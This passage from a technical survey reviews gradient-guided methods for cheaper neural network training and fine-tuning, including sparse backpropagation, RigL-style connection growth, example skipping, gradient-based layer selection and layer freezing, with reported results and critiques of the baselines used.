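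TinyPropv2, the second version of the method, also skips the entire backward pass for examples that score below a threshold. Rüb and colleagues tested it on eight datasets of images, sounds and sensor readings, mostly by fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 96.12% for full updates and 93.8% for the first version. Across the eight datasets, its accuracy averaged about 0.7 points lower than with full training, and it used as little as 10% of the computation in some cases. Methods that choose whole layers or units to update were nearly as accurate. A rule based on velocity, the change in a unit's outputs over time, reached 95.25% on CIFAR-10 and was slightly better than TinyPropv2 on photos of food.

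SEBP, a more recent method for language models, resembles meProp but drops rows of the error signal, where each row belongs to one token of text. It keeps a fixed number of rows (Topchii, Panchenko and Chekalina, 2026, *Acceleration of Backpropagation in Linear Layers of Transformer Models*). Many training texts are much shorter than the length a model is set up for, so padding tokens fill the gap and produce errors of zero or almost zero. Removing their rows leaves the weight gradient nearly unchanged, and every weight can still receive an update.

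The backward pass ran about 2.15 times faster for BERT-base, an older language model with a 512-token limit, and about twice as fast for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Llama's training curves were nearly identical to those of ordinary fine-tuning. But when texts filled Llama's limit of 4,096 tokens, less than 1% of the error signal was zero, compared with 87% for 512-token texts. The speed-up therefore comes mainly from skipping unnecessary work, much of which could also be avoided by padding each batch only to the length of its longest text. The standard DeepSpeed library gave a larger speed-up on BERT, about 3.1 times, but used more memory than SEBP in the Llama tests.

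### Using gradients to choose connections

Gradient size can also guide which connections to include in a sparse network, where most weights are fixed at zero to make the finished model smaller and faster. A connection whose weight is zero still has a gradient, because the gradient of W_ij is δ_i·x_j, which doesn't contain W_ij. A large gradient suggests that the loss would fall quickly if the connection were switched on.

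Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, built a method called RigL on this. It starts from a random sparse network. Every 100 steps, it removes a share of the active connections (30% at first), choosing those with the smallest weights, and activates the same number of inactive ones with the largest gradients. New connections start at zero, so they don't change the network's output until training changes their weights. RigL computes the gradient of every possible connection only once every 100 steps, which keeps the average computation close to that of the sparse network.

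Evci and colleagues trained a 50-layer image network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. Their comparison includes an older method, SET, which removes connections in the same way but adds new ones at random:

| Method | Accuracy, 80% of weights zero | Accuracy, 90% of weights zero | Training computation relative to a dense network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random connections | 70.6% | 65.8% | 0.23 / 0.10 |
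| Adding at random (SET) | 72.9% | 69.6% | 0.23 / 0.10 |
| Adding by gradient (RigL) | 74.6% | 72.0% | 0.23 / 0.10 |
| RigL, five times as many steps | 76.6% | 75.7% | 1.14 / 0.52 |
| Dense network | 76.8% | 76.8% | 1 |

Choosing connections by gradient scored 1.7 to 2.4 points higher than choosing them at random, which is direct evidence that the gradient helps identify useful connections. It didn't close the gap to the dense network within the same number of steps. At 80%, training for longer nearly closed the gap, but it took more computation than training the dense network.

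Computing a gradient for every possible connection is awkward in common software, which tends to build the full gradient in memory. *Top-KAST* (Jayakumar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by selecting connections based on weight size. The forward pass uses the largest weights, and the backward pass updates those plus the next largest, so that a weight just outside the active set can grow into it. A penalty on the weights in use keeps the selection from becoming fixed too early. Top-KAST was about as accurate as RigL on ImageNet with the same amount of computation, and more accurate when 98 or 99% of the weights were zero. Picking the extra weights at random worked much better when 90% of the weights were zero, but far worse at higher percentages.

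An earlier method, AC/DC, alternates sparse phases, which train only the active connections, with dense phases, which train every weight. In *AC/DC on a Budget*, Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026) found that many of the weights brought back in the dense phases are near zero but receive large gradients. They replace each dense phase with ARC, which starts with a probe over a few batches. ARC then trains the active connections together with the inactive ones that had the largest gradients, and prunes the network back by weight size.

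With 95% of ResNet-50's weights at zero, ARC reached 73.09% accuracy on ImageNet using 0.24 times the computation of dense training. AC/DC reached 73.14% using 0.53 times, and RigL reached 69.70% using 0.13 times. For a small GPT-2 language model with 80% of its weights at zero, ARC reached a perplexity of 21.25, against 23.03 for AC/DC (lower is better), in a single run of each. ARC reduces the number of operations, but Nittala and colleagues' code stores zeros like any other number and gave no speedup, a common problem for sparse methods on GPUs.

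### Skipping whole examples

The same reasoning applies to training examples. When a network already classifies a picture correctly and confidently, the loss is small and the gradient usually is too, so the backward pass for that picture changes the network little. Jiang, Wong and colleagues (2019) proposed Selective-Backprop in *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers*. It runs the forward pass on every example and the backward pass only on some. The probability of keeping an example is its loss percentile among recent examples, raised to a power β. With β = 2, an example with a median loss has a one-in-four chance of being kept, and about a third of all examples get a backward pass. Each step still updates all the parameters, using only the selected examples.

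The backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so running it on only a share k of the examples cuts the training time to roughly (1 + 2k)/3 of the original. Jiang and colleagues skipped about 70% of the backward passes when training on photos of house numbers, which halved the training time, close to what the formula predicts. Across three image datasets, their method reached a target error up to 3.5 times faster than ordinary training. The target in the house-number experiment was 1.2 times the final error of ordinary training, so that figure measures the time to reach a slightly worse model. Reusing each example's loss for two further passes through the data saved another 26%.

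The loss or gradient norm of each example isn't enough to predict the effect of skipping many examples together, because small gradients that point the same way can add up to a large one, and large gradients in opposite directions may cancel. *CAPSkip* (Choi, 2026) measures the sum of the skipped gradients at the network's last layer, where each example's gradient can be computed from quantities the forward pass has already produced. It sorts the correctly classified examples by the size of their last-layer gradient and, starting from the smallest, skips as many as it can while the norm of their summed gradient is at most 9% of the norm of the whole batch's last-layer gradient.

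Choi gives an example with a limit of 0.5, where the three smallest gradients are (0.9, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 2). Skipping only the first would remove a gradient of length 0.9, which exceeds the limit. Skipping the first two would remove a sum of (−0.1, 0), whose length of 0.1 is within the limit. The lengths of the first two add up to 1.9, so a rule that summed lengths would skip neither. A rule that stopped at the first violation would also skip nothing. CAPSkip therefore checks every possible cut-off.

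Choi fine-tuned DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on the 100-class image dataset CIFAR-100. CAPSkip ran the backward pass on about 35% of the examples and took 57.6% as long as ordinary training over the same 103 passes through the data. Both averaged 87.25% accuracy. When ordinary training ran for the same amount of time as CAPSkip, which is a fairer comparison, it completed 59 passes and reached 87.00%. CAPSkip was 0.25 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.42 over three runs.

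That gain is small, and the controls make it harder to credit to the selection rule. Selective-Backprop, run with the same efficient code, scored 0.39 points below ordinary training given equal time. Another control drew a random group of examples, skipped half of the group before the forward pass, and doubled the weight of the rest. It matched ordinary training. CAPSkip was 0.24 points ahead of this control, but the interval, −0.13 to 0.61, includes zero. Choi also cites a 2023 study by Balles, Archambeau and Zappella in which neither loss-based selection nor matching the batch's gradient consistently beat a random subset.

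When Choi trained an 18-layer network from scratch, CAPSkip kept about 74% of the examples, because fewer were classified correctly and safe to skip. A run of 100 to 200 passes took 7 to 8% less time, but the time to reach a given accuracy did not clearly differ. Raising the limit from 9% to 100% of the last-layer gradient lowered accuracy by 3.75 points. Adding the skipped gradient back at the last layer did not clearly recover the lost accuracy, since the layers below still learned only from the kept examples.

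## Choosing layers by gradient size when fine-tuning

When fine-tuning data differ from the original training data in only one respect, the layers that handle it should have the largest gradients. Freezing the other layers would save memory and protect what the network has already learned. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that the best layers to tune depend on how the data have changed. Later methods for language models use gradients to find those layers automatically.

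### Which layers suit which change

Surgical fine-tuning updates a small contiguous group of layers and freezes the rest. Engineers often tuned only the last few layers, to reuse the features that earlier layers had learned. Lee and colleagues also tried tuning the early and middle layers. They trained image networks on a large source dataset and then fine-tuned one block at a time on a small target dataset. They sorted the differences between the two datasets, called distribution shifts, into three main kinds:

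- **Input-level:** the pictures look different, for example because of noise or blur, but show the same things. Tuning the first block worked best.
- **Feature-level:** the classes keep their names but have different members, such as a "vegetables" class with other vegetables in it. Tuning a middle block worked best.
- **Output-level:** the pictures stay the same, but the right answers relate to them differently. In one dataset, label 0 became 9, label 1 became 8, and so on. Tuning the last layer worked best.

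On all seven datasets of these kinds, training only the best block beat training the whole network. The gain was almost 3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and nearly 8 points on flipped labels.

Two further datasets contain changes that arose naturally. Camelyon17 has medical images from several hospitals, whose lighting differs. FMoW has satellite images of buildings and land use, and the target images come from Africa. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on only 100 images for Camelyon17 and 62 for FMoW. They first used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches, and later repeated the work with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. These are the accuracies on the target data, in percent:

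| Layers tuned | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW | FMoW, larger model, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| All | 92.3 | 96.4 | 38.9 | 29.2 | 52.9 |
| Embedding (first layer) | 95.6 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 41.8 | 50.1 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 51.6 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 52.4 |
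| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 52.3 |

With SGD, tuning only the embedding layer on Camelyon17 beat a full update by 3.3 points, and tuning the last three blocks on FMoW beat it by 6 points. These gains depend on picking the right layers, since choosing at random among the four partial options would have averaged 91.4% on Camelyon17 and 39.4% on FMoW, about the same as full updates.

The advantage was smaller with AdamW, which Lee and colleagues used for both the original training and fine-tuning. On Camelyon17, the AdamW model was more accurate before fine-tuning than the best SGD model after fine-tuning, and choosing the right layer added only half a point over a full update. On FMoW, full updates made the smaller model worse than no fine-tuning, so freezing layers still helped a lot. The larger model did best with a full update, but its 0.5-point lead over updating only the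 last three blocks is within the variation between runs.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea more directly by adding noise to one block of a trained network and then tuning each part separately. When the noise was in the first block, tuning that block alone restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for a full update and 34 to 69% for tuning any other part. When the noise was in a later part of the network, tuning the damaged part beat a full update by less than a point, and when it was in the last layer, tuning the third block worked just as well.

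Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, found a similar pattern in models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. They fine-tuned each region of the network alone and measured how far its weights moved relative to their size. A change in lighting or colour moved the vision region most, and rewording the instructions moved the language region most. New objects mainly moved the vision region and the region that produces actions. The pattern held in all five models, which had between 93 million and 7 billion parameters. Syed and colleagues caution that the distance moved is an imperfect measure of how much a region needs training, because a region with many parameters can also move to make up for errors elsewhere.

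### Why a full update can do worse

Lee and colleagues analysed a two-layer network that computes vᵀφ(Bx), where B is the first layer, v is the last layer, and φ sets negative numbers to zero.

Suppose every input x becomes Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and the correct outputs stay the same. Replacing the first-layer weights B with BA⁻¹ undoes the change exactly. Retraining only the last-layer weights v may not be enough. For example, if A flips the sign of every input and the hidden values were all positive before, they are now all negative, φ turns them into zeros, and no choice of v can recover the answer. If instead the inputs stay the same and every correct output is multiplied by t, replacing v with t·v fixes the problem. Changing only the first layer can fail in this case, because if t is −1 and v has only positive entries, no choice of B lets the network produce a negative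 output.

In these two cases, updating one layer is enough, but a full update could make the same change. To explain why a full update might do worse, Lee and colleagues studied a network without φ and a target dataset that mixes familiar inputs with inputs that point in new directions.

A small example shows how a full update can make a network forget part of what it knew. A network outputs v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃), with v = 1 and b = (1, 1, 0), and the correct function is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃. The network fit the source data perfectly because x₃ was always zero there. The target dataset has two examples, one with x₁ = 1 and one with x₃ = 1, with all other inputs zero. Tuning only b raises b₃ to 2 and changes nothing else, which gives the correct function. Tuning both v and b with very small steps ends at about v = 1.50, b₁ = 0.67 and b₃ = 1.34, which also fits both examples. But neither example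 involves x₂, so b₂ is still 1, and the network now outputs 1.50 instead of 1 when x₂ = 1 and the other inputs are zero.

In the general case, the theorem shows that, with high probability, tuning the first layer reaches zero loss on the target distribution, while a full update has a positive loss throughout training. The proof needs enough target examples to cover the new directions, but fewer than the number of directions in the source data. In the small example, a third target example with x₂ = 1 would remove the problem. Lee and colleagues therefore expect freezing to help less as the target dataset grows. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gap between tuning the first block and a full update did shrink with more data.

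Forgetting can be severe if the training signal is weak. Lee and colleagues also adapted a network to corrupted ImageNet pictures without labels, one picture at a time, by training it to make confident, consistent predictions on altered copies of each picture. When they kept the changes from one picture to the next, updating the whole network reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

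### Relative gradient norm as an automatic rule

Finding the best block by trial takes one fine-tuning run per block. Lee and colleagues tested whether gradients could identify it in a single run. Their rule, Auto-RGN, scores each weight matrix and bias vector by its relative gradient norm, ‖g‖/‖θ‖, where θ is the parameters and g is their gradient. In every pass through the data, it rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplies the learning rate for each matrix or vector by its score. In the three-weight chain, the scores are 0.5, 2 and 8. If the rescaling divides by the largest score, w3 trains at the full rate, w2 at a quarter of it and w1 at a sixteenth.

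Auto-RGN is a soft form of selection that saves no computation, since it needs every gradient and still changes nearly every layer. Its effect is clearest with Adam, whose steps hardly depend on gradient size. Multiplying the learning rate by the score restores larger steps for layers with large relative gradients.

| Dataset | Kind of shift | Full update | Auto-RGN | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
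| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Input | 79.9% | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | Input | 50.7% | 51.2% | 51.6% |
| Living-17 | Feature | 92.8% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30 | Feature | 79.3% | 80.6% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels | Output | 85.9% | 87.7% | 93.8% |
| Waterbirds | Output | 88.0% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | Output | 82.2% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

Auto-RGN matched or beat full updates on every dataset, but its average gain was 0.8 points, compared with 2.8 for training only the best single block. It did worst on output-level shifts, where training only the last layer works best, and gained nothing on two of those three datasets. Another gradient rule froze the layers whose gradients were noisiest across examples. It was usually worse than a full update and reached only 17.3% on the flipped labels.

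In the experiment with added noise, where the researchers knew which block was damaged, Auto-RGN gave that block higher learning rates than the others. When the first block was damaged, Auto-RGN reached 92.0%, close to the 92.5% from tuning that block alone. Lee and colleagues did not try random multipliers of similar sizes, so their results on real data don't show how much of Auto-RGN's small gain comes from the gradients.

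### AdaGradSelect: gradients first, then counts

Kumar, Gupta and Chawla (2025), in *AdaGradSelect*, applied greedy selection to small language models. In a preliminary experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on mathematical problems. At every step they added up the gradient norms of the weights in each block and updated only the 10% of blocks (2 of 25) with the largest totals. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, was close to that from updating every block, and training took about 15% less time. The first few blocks received most of the updates.

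Ranking the blocks at every step still requires every block's gradient. AdaGradSelect replaces most of these rankings with a record of past choices. During the first pass through the data, each step does the following:

1. With probability ε, it explores: it computes the gradients of all blocks and selects the top k% by gradient norm. The value of ε falls exponentially as training goes on.
2. Otherwise, it draws the blocks at random, with probabilities that favour those it has selected most often.
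3. It updates the selected blocks and adds one to the count of each.

From the second pass on, the method never explores, so it makes every choice by the random draw.

The draw uses a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Each block's parameter is its count plus a small constant δ, which gives every block some chance. A block's average probability is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. With counts of 8, 1 and 1 and δ = 1, the parameters are 9, 2 and 2, and the average probabilities are 69%, 15% and 15%.

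After the first pass, AdaGradSelect no longer uses gradients to select blocks. It draws them based on earlier selection counts, and each draw adds to those counts, so blocks favoured early tend to stay favoured. If it draws one block per step, each block's expected share of later updates equals its average probability at the end of the first pass. The method could therefore miss a block that becomes important later.

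Kumar and colleagues tested three models with 0.5, 1 and 3.8 billion parameters. With 30% of the blocks selected, AdaGradSelect scored 52.4%, 55.0% and 85.4% on GSM8K, compared with 51.5%, 54.4% and 85.4% for full updates. On MATH, a harder test, it scored 1.7 points higher than full updates on the smallest model and 1.5 and 1.1 points lower on the other two. With 10% of the blocks selected, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell to 50.1% on GSM8K, below both full updates and LoRA. Training was about 12% faster than with full updates and used 35% less GPU memory.

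Differences of a point or two are hard to interpret here. On MATH, selecting 20% of the blocks was worse than selecting 10% for two of the three models, which suggests noise of about that size. Kumar and colleagues report no variation between runs because their models always give the most likely answer, but this doesn't remove the randomness in training.

The AdaGradSelect paper compares its method only with LoRA and full updates. A baseline that chose blocks at random would have shown whether the gradients matter. Most updates went to the early blocks, so a baseline that always trained those blocks would also have shown this.

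### GRASS: measuring again as training goes on

Tian, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *GRASS*, argue that the important layers differ between tasks and change during training, so a method has to keep measuring. Their score is the mean gradient norm. For layer l with N_l parameters and gradient g_t at step t, measured over T steps, it is

m_l = (1/T) · Σ_t √(‖g_t‖² / N_l).

Dividing by N_l gives a typical gradient per weight, so a layer doesn't score higher just because it is larger. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

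p_l = exp(m_l/τ) / Σ_i exp(m_i/τ).

The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the method favours high scores. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and τ = 1, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. At τ = 5 they are 27%, 33% and 40%.

Training begins with a 150-step probe that runs the forward and backward passes without changing any weights. GRASS then uses these probabilities to draw a few layers, usually two, and trains them for 25 steps while the others stay frozen. It then updates the scores and draws again. Each new score is a weighted average of the latest measurement and the old score. Frozen layers produce no gradients and keep their old scores, so a layer that scored low in the probe may go a long time without a new measurement.

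Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on mathematical problems and tested them on six sets of arithmetic questions. The table gives the average accuracy. LISA, an earlier method, picks layers uniformly at random.

| Method | TinyLlama (1B) | Gemma (2B) | LLaMA2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | 33.48% | 60.16% | 60.46% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 32.04% | 59.16% | 59.11% |
| LISA | 33.63% | 56.46% | 56.57% |
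| GRASS, probabilities fixed after the probe | 30.69% | 59.00% | 56.59% |
| GRASS | 34.22% | 60.65% | 59.59% |

GRASS beat LISA on all three models and came within a point of full updates on LLaMA2. Most of its advantage disappeared when the probabilities stayed fixed after the probe. This version scored well above LISA on Gemma, well below it on TinyLlama and about the same on LLaMA2, so a single early measurement was no better on average than choosing layers uniformly at random. This result is a reason for caution about methods that measure only once, such as *Aletheia* (2026), which probes with five batches and then applies LoRA to the layers with the largest gradients.

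One of the six tests, AQuA, distorts the LLaMA2 averages. Its questions are multiple choice with five options, so guessing gives 20%. GRASS scored 23.6% on it, full updates 18.9%, and GRASS with fixed probabilities 13.8%. On the other five tests, full updates averaged 68.8%, GRASS 66.8%, GRASS with fixed probabilities 65.1%, and LISA 63.9%. Excluding AQuA leaves the order of the methods the same but increases the lead of full updates over GRASS from 0.9 to 2.0 points.

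LISA is also the only comparison with uniform random selection, but it used a higher learning rate than GRASS and drew new layers every 10 steps instead of every 25. When GRASS also switched every 10 steps, its LLaMA2 average fell to 57.12%, only about half a point above LISA. Much of GRASS's lead may therefore come from switching less often. Running GRASS with equal probabilities and everything else unchanged would have separated this effect from that of choosing layers by gradient size.

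Increasing the number of layers trained at a time helped more than changing any other setting. With eight active layers, switched every 50 steps, GRASS reached 62.46% on LLaMA2, 2 points above full updates. This was the best of 15 settings that Tian and colleagues compared on the same six tests, but they list only one learning rate for full updates. They suggest that training a few layers at a time may reduce overfitting.

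Studies also disagree about whether the important layers differ between tasks. Tian and colleagues found that layer 20 of TinyLlama had a high mean gradient norm on commonsense questions but was less prominent in arithmetic. Quélennec and colleagues found that a network's ranking of layers by gradient norm stays largely the same across tasks.

### Comparisons with random choice

*Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does include a random control, at least for images. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss. Each step moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights, which takes two backward passes. The sparse version, SL-SAM, runs both passes for only about a fifth of the layers. It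 adjusts each layer's probability of being chosen according to the gradient norms of the layers already drawn, but never lets it fall below a minimum.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-100. SL-SAM reached 87.83% accuracy, almost the same as SAM on all layers (87.86%), while choosing layers uniformly at random gave 86.19%. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy was already about 98%, the gap between SL-SAM and random choice was 0.19 points.

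However, the random version may have trained far fewer parameters, which may explain some of the 1.64-point gap on CIFAR-100. SL-SAM tends to select large layers, so the one-fifth of layers it drew contained about 47% of the parameters. A uniform draw of the same number of layers would contain about 20% on average.

Cheng and colleagues also tried pure greedy selection, which failed to converge. In the first pass through the data, 137 of the 200 layers received no update. Greedy selection had worked for Kumar and colleagues, who selected whole blocks, a much larger unit. Cheng and colleagues' language experiments had no random control, and the differences were small. Across eight tests of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SL-SAM averaged 59.36%, compared with 59.29% for SAM on all layers and 59.04% for ordinary AdamW.

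Liu and Litman (2025), in *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction*, trained language models to recognize why a writer had changed a text. At each step, their method sorts the layers by gradient norm and splits them into two groups at the point that minimizes the sum of the variances within the groups. For example, it would split norms of 10, 9, 3, 2 and 1 between 9 and 3. The method then trains LoRA matrices only in the group with the larger norms.

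With Llama 3.1, this gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 50.2 on student essays, against 33.5 for four randomly chosen layers. On a second collection of texts, the scores were 49.2 and 48.9. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of which layers were trained from the effect of how many, since the random version always trained four and the number in the gradient version varied. Liu and Litman also tried two other scores in place of the gradient norm, the size of a layer's weights and the similarity between its input and output. The gradient norm was best on only one of the four measures they reported.

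Syed and colleagues controlled the number of trainable parameters more carefully. Before fine-tuning a robot model, they scored each region using ten unlabelled observations, combining a gradient norm with a measure of how much the region's activity differed from that on the original data. They then divided a fixed number of LoRA parameters among the regions in proportion to the scores. For a 7-billion-parameter model facing all the kinds of change at once, the results were as follows:

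| How the LoRA parameters were divided | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| At random | 42.8% |
| All to the region that needed the most change | 56.1% |
| Equally | 61.9% |
| By gradient norm alone | 68.8% |
| By the combined score | 73.4% |
| Full update, for comparison | 74.6% |

Dividing the trainable parameters by gradient norm beat dividing them equally by about 7 points. Giving them all to one region was worse than an equal division, though a mixture of changes is a hard case for that strategy. In tests on a real robot arm, reworded instructions affected mainly the language region, and selection helped most with these instructions. With 3.1 million trainable parameters, using the combined score led to 21 successes in 30 attempts. An equal division of about the same number led to 7, and updating all 7.5 billion parameters led to 22. When objects partly hid the target, the scores were spread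 over many layers, and no way of dividing the parameters was clearly better than the others.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, took an 18-layer image network that made 453 errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and measured the gradient norm of each of its seven groups of layers on those errors. Because there were only seven groups, he could retrain every possible choice of three, 35 in all. The three groups with the largest gradients ranked 11th, with a net reduction of 7 errors. The best choice removed 18, and the worst added 20.

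Gradient size was still somewhat informative. Choices that included the group with the largest gradient removed 6.2 errors on average, while the others added 1.4. The most harmful choices came mostly from groups with small gradients. Pasichnyk concluded that the ranking is more useful for deciding which layers to leave alone than which to retrain. The test had no new data for the network to adapt to, and the 35 results differed by less than 0.4 points of accuracy, so even a good rule could have gained little.

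## Freezing layers that have stopped changing

A gradient norm measures how strongly the loss depends on a layer at one moment. Other methods track each layer during training and freeze it once it stops changing, on the assumption that it has finished learning and that computing its gradients is no longer useful.

### Early layers settle first

The idea rests on an observation about the order in which layers settle. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared each layer at many points in training with the same layer at the end. They compared outputs because two layers can hold the same information in different neurons, which a comparison of weights would miss. A neuron's outputs on a fixed set of inputs form a list of numbers, and the lists of all the neurons in a layer span a space. The comparison has two steps:

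1. Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the layer's outputs vary most. The method keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variation and discards the rest as mostly noise.
2. Canonical correlation analysis recombines the remaining directions of the two versions so that they match as closely as possible, and computes a correlation for each matched pair.

The average correlation is the similarity score. Swapping or rescaling neurons doesn't lower it.

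In two image networks trained on CIFAR-10, the layers nearest the input reached their final form first, although the very top layers were an exception. Raghu and colleagues tried "freeze training", which freezes layer i of n after a fraction i/n of the training time, so layer 2 of 10 stops training after 20%. Averaged over ten runs, this reduced computation and improved accuracy on new images.

The similarity score compares each layer with its state in the finished network, so it can only show after training when a layer could have been frozen. That final state also may not be the best one for the layer. Later methods try to detect during training when a layer can be frozen.

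### Freezing on a schedule

The simplest way is to decide in advance. Brock, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *FreezeOut*, gave each layer its own learning rate, which falls to zero along a cosine curve:

α_i(t) = ½ · α_i(0) · (1 + cos(πt/t_i)).

Here t is the fraction of training completed and t_i is the point at which layer i stops training. Once a layer's learning rate reaches zero, the backward pass skips that layer. The user chooses when the first layer stops, and the other layers' stopping points are evenly spaced from there to the end of training. One variant cubes these times, so a layer due to stop at 0.5 stops at 0.125, and later layers get a larger share of the training. Another divides each layer's starting learning rate by t_i to make up for its shorter training.

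On DenseNets, in which each layer feeds many later ones, FreezeOut saved up to 20% of the training time and raised the test error by up to 3% in relative terms. An error of 25% would become 25.75%, a much smaller change than the "3% loss in accuracy" in the paper's abstract suggests. Wide ResNets, whose residual connections skip layers, trained 20% faster with no loss of accuracy. VGG, an older design without skip connections, gained nothing. Brock and colleagues suggest that the method may need skip connections to work. They also compared FreezeOut with training for fewer epochs (passes through the data), a useful control because 100 epochs with freezing took about as long as 80 without.

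In *Layer Freezing & Data Sieving*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2022) chose to freeze layers of sparse networks on a schedule after finding that the layers' gradient norms kept fluctuating, because their training method regularly removes connections and adds others. Their system, SpFDE, sets a target for total computation, works out when freezing must begin to meet it, and then freezes one block after another. For the same computation, freezing each block permanently gave higher accuracy than schedules that froze and resumed. With 90% of a ResNet-32's weights at zero, SpFDE scored 71.25% on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.30% for the sparse method it builds on, and used 27% less computation. Part of that saving came from leaving out 20% of the training examples.

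### Measuring when a layer has settled

Liu, Agarwal and Venkataraman (2021), in *AutoFreeze*, estimate from the gradients when a language model's layers have settled during fine-tuning. The method adds up each layer's gradients over an interval, a fifth of an epoch by default, and compares the norm of the total with the previous one:

c = | ‖Δ_previous‖ − ‖Δ_current‖ | / ‖Δ_previous‖.

A norm that falls from 10 to 8 gives c = 0.2. AutoFreeze checks the layers in order from the input, freezes each one whose c is below the median c of the layers still in training, and stops at the first layer that doesn't meet this condition. If four layers score 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the median is 0.25 and only the first layer freezes. The third layer also scores below the median, but it can't freeze until the second does.

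Liu and colleagues chose the median by comparing the rule with SVCCA scores computed afterwards. The 25th percentile froze too few layers, and the 75th reduced accuracy. On six tasks with BERT-base, which has 12 blocks, fine-tuning ran 1.55 to 2.05 times faster and scores fell by at most about 0.1 points. On a small dataset of paraphrases, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 86.3%, whereas freezing the first nine blocks from the start reduced it to 76.5%.

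However, c measures how much the gradient norm changes, regardless of its size. A layer whose norm stays at 10 scores 0 and appears to have finished learning, while one whose norm falls from 0.2 to 0.1 scores 0.5 and keeps training. Some layers also fall below the median even when all of them are still learning. These problems matter less in fine-tuning, where the early layers start out nearly right.

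*Egeria* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares layer outputs instead. It takes a snapshot of the network during training, compresses the weights to 8-bit numbers, and runs this reference model on spare CPUs. At regular intervals, such as every 300 steps for a ResNet-56, it measures how similar a layer's outputs are for each pair of examples in the current batch, in both the network and the reference model. The difference between the two sets of similarities is the layer's "plasticity". When plasticity has been nearly flat for about ten checks in a row, Egeria freezes the layer and moves on to the next. It freezes nothing early in training, while the loss is still falling fast.

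Across seven models, Egeria reached the target accuracy 19 to 43% faster than ordinary training. When Wang and colleagues tuned AutoFreeze to save as much time as Egeria on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, AutoFreeze lost 1.5 points of accuracy. AutoFreeze was designed for language models, and the researchers had to adapt it themselves, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The two methods performed about equally well in fine-tuning BERT.

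A third option is to learn the decision from examples. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *SmartFRZ*, trained a network to completion, then trained it again and measured how similar each layer's outputs were to those of the finished copy. A layer whose similarity had levelled off counted as ready to freeze. With these labels, they trained a small predictor that looks at the recent history of 1,024 randomly sampled weights from a layer. They trained the predictor once, on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, and reused it for other networks and datasets. The table gives their results for ResNet-50:

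| Method | Accuracy, fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 | Time saved | Accuracy, ImageNet from scratch | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | 81.68% | – | 76.89% | – |
| Fixed schedule | 81.48% | 26% | 75.45% | 20% |
| AutoFreeze | 81.30% | 21% | 74.06% | 13% |
| SmartFRZ | 81.73% | 29% | 76.80% | 20% |

In fine-tuning, the methods differ by less than half a point, about as much as some of them vary between runs. The choice of rule matters far more when training from scratch, where AutoFreeze loses almost 3 points.

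### Neurons at equilibrium

The same test can apply to single neurons. Bragagnolo, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *To update or not to update?*, run a small fixed set of held-out images through the network after every epoch. For each neuron, they compute the cosine similarity φ between its outputs now and an epoch ago. The neuron's velocity is

v_t = (φ_t − φ_{t−1}) − ½·v_{t−1}.

If the absolute value of v is below 0.001, the neuron is "at equilibrium" and gets no updates in the next epoch. The method retests every neuron after each epoch, so a frozen neuron can resume training.

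Equilibrium here means that φ has stopped changing, even if the outputs have not. A neuron with φ = 0.9 after every epoch counts as being at equilibrium, although its outputs turn by about 26 degrees each time. Bragagnolo and colleagues regard this as oscillation caused by, for example, a high learning rate. In their ResNet-32, most neurons settled at similarities close to 1, so this mattered little.

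Their experiments include a control that froze neurons at random, with the probability set to save about as much computation:

| Network and dataset | Full update | Random freezing | Equilibrium rule | Backward computation saved by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 92.85% | 92.23% | 92.96% | 39% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.90% | 69.45% | 69.62% | 23% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.71% | 84.27% | 84.35% | 64% |
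| DeepLabv3, COCO | 67.71% | 67.02% | 67.22% | 29% |

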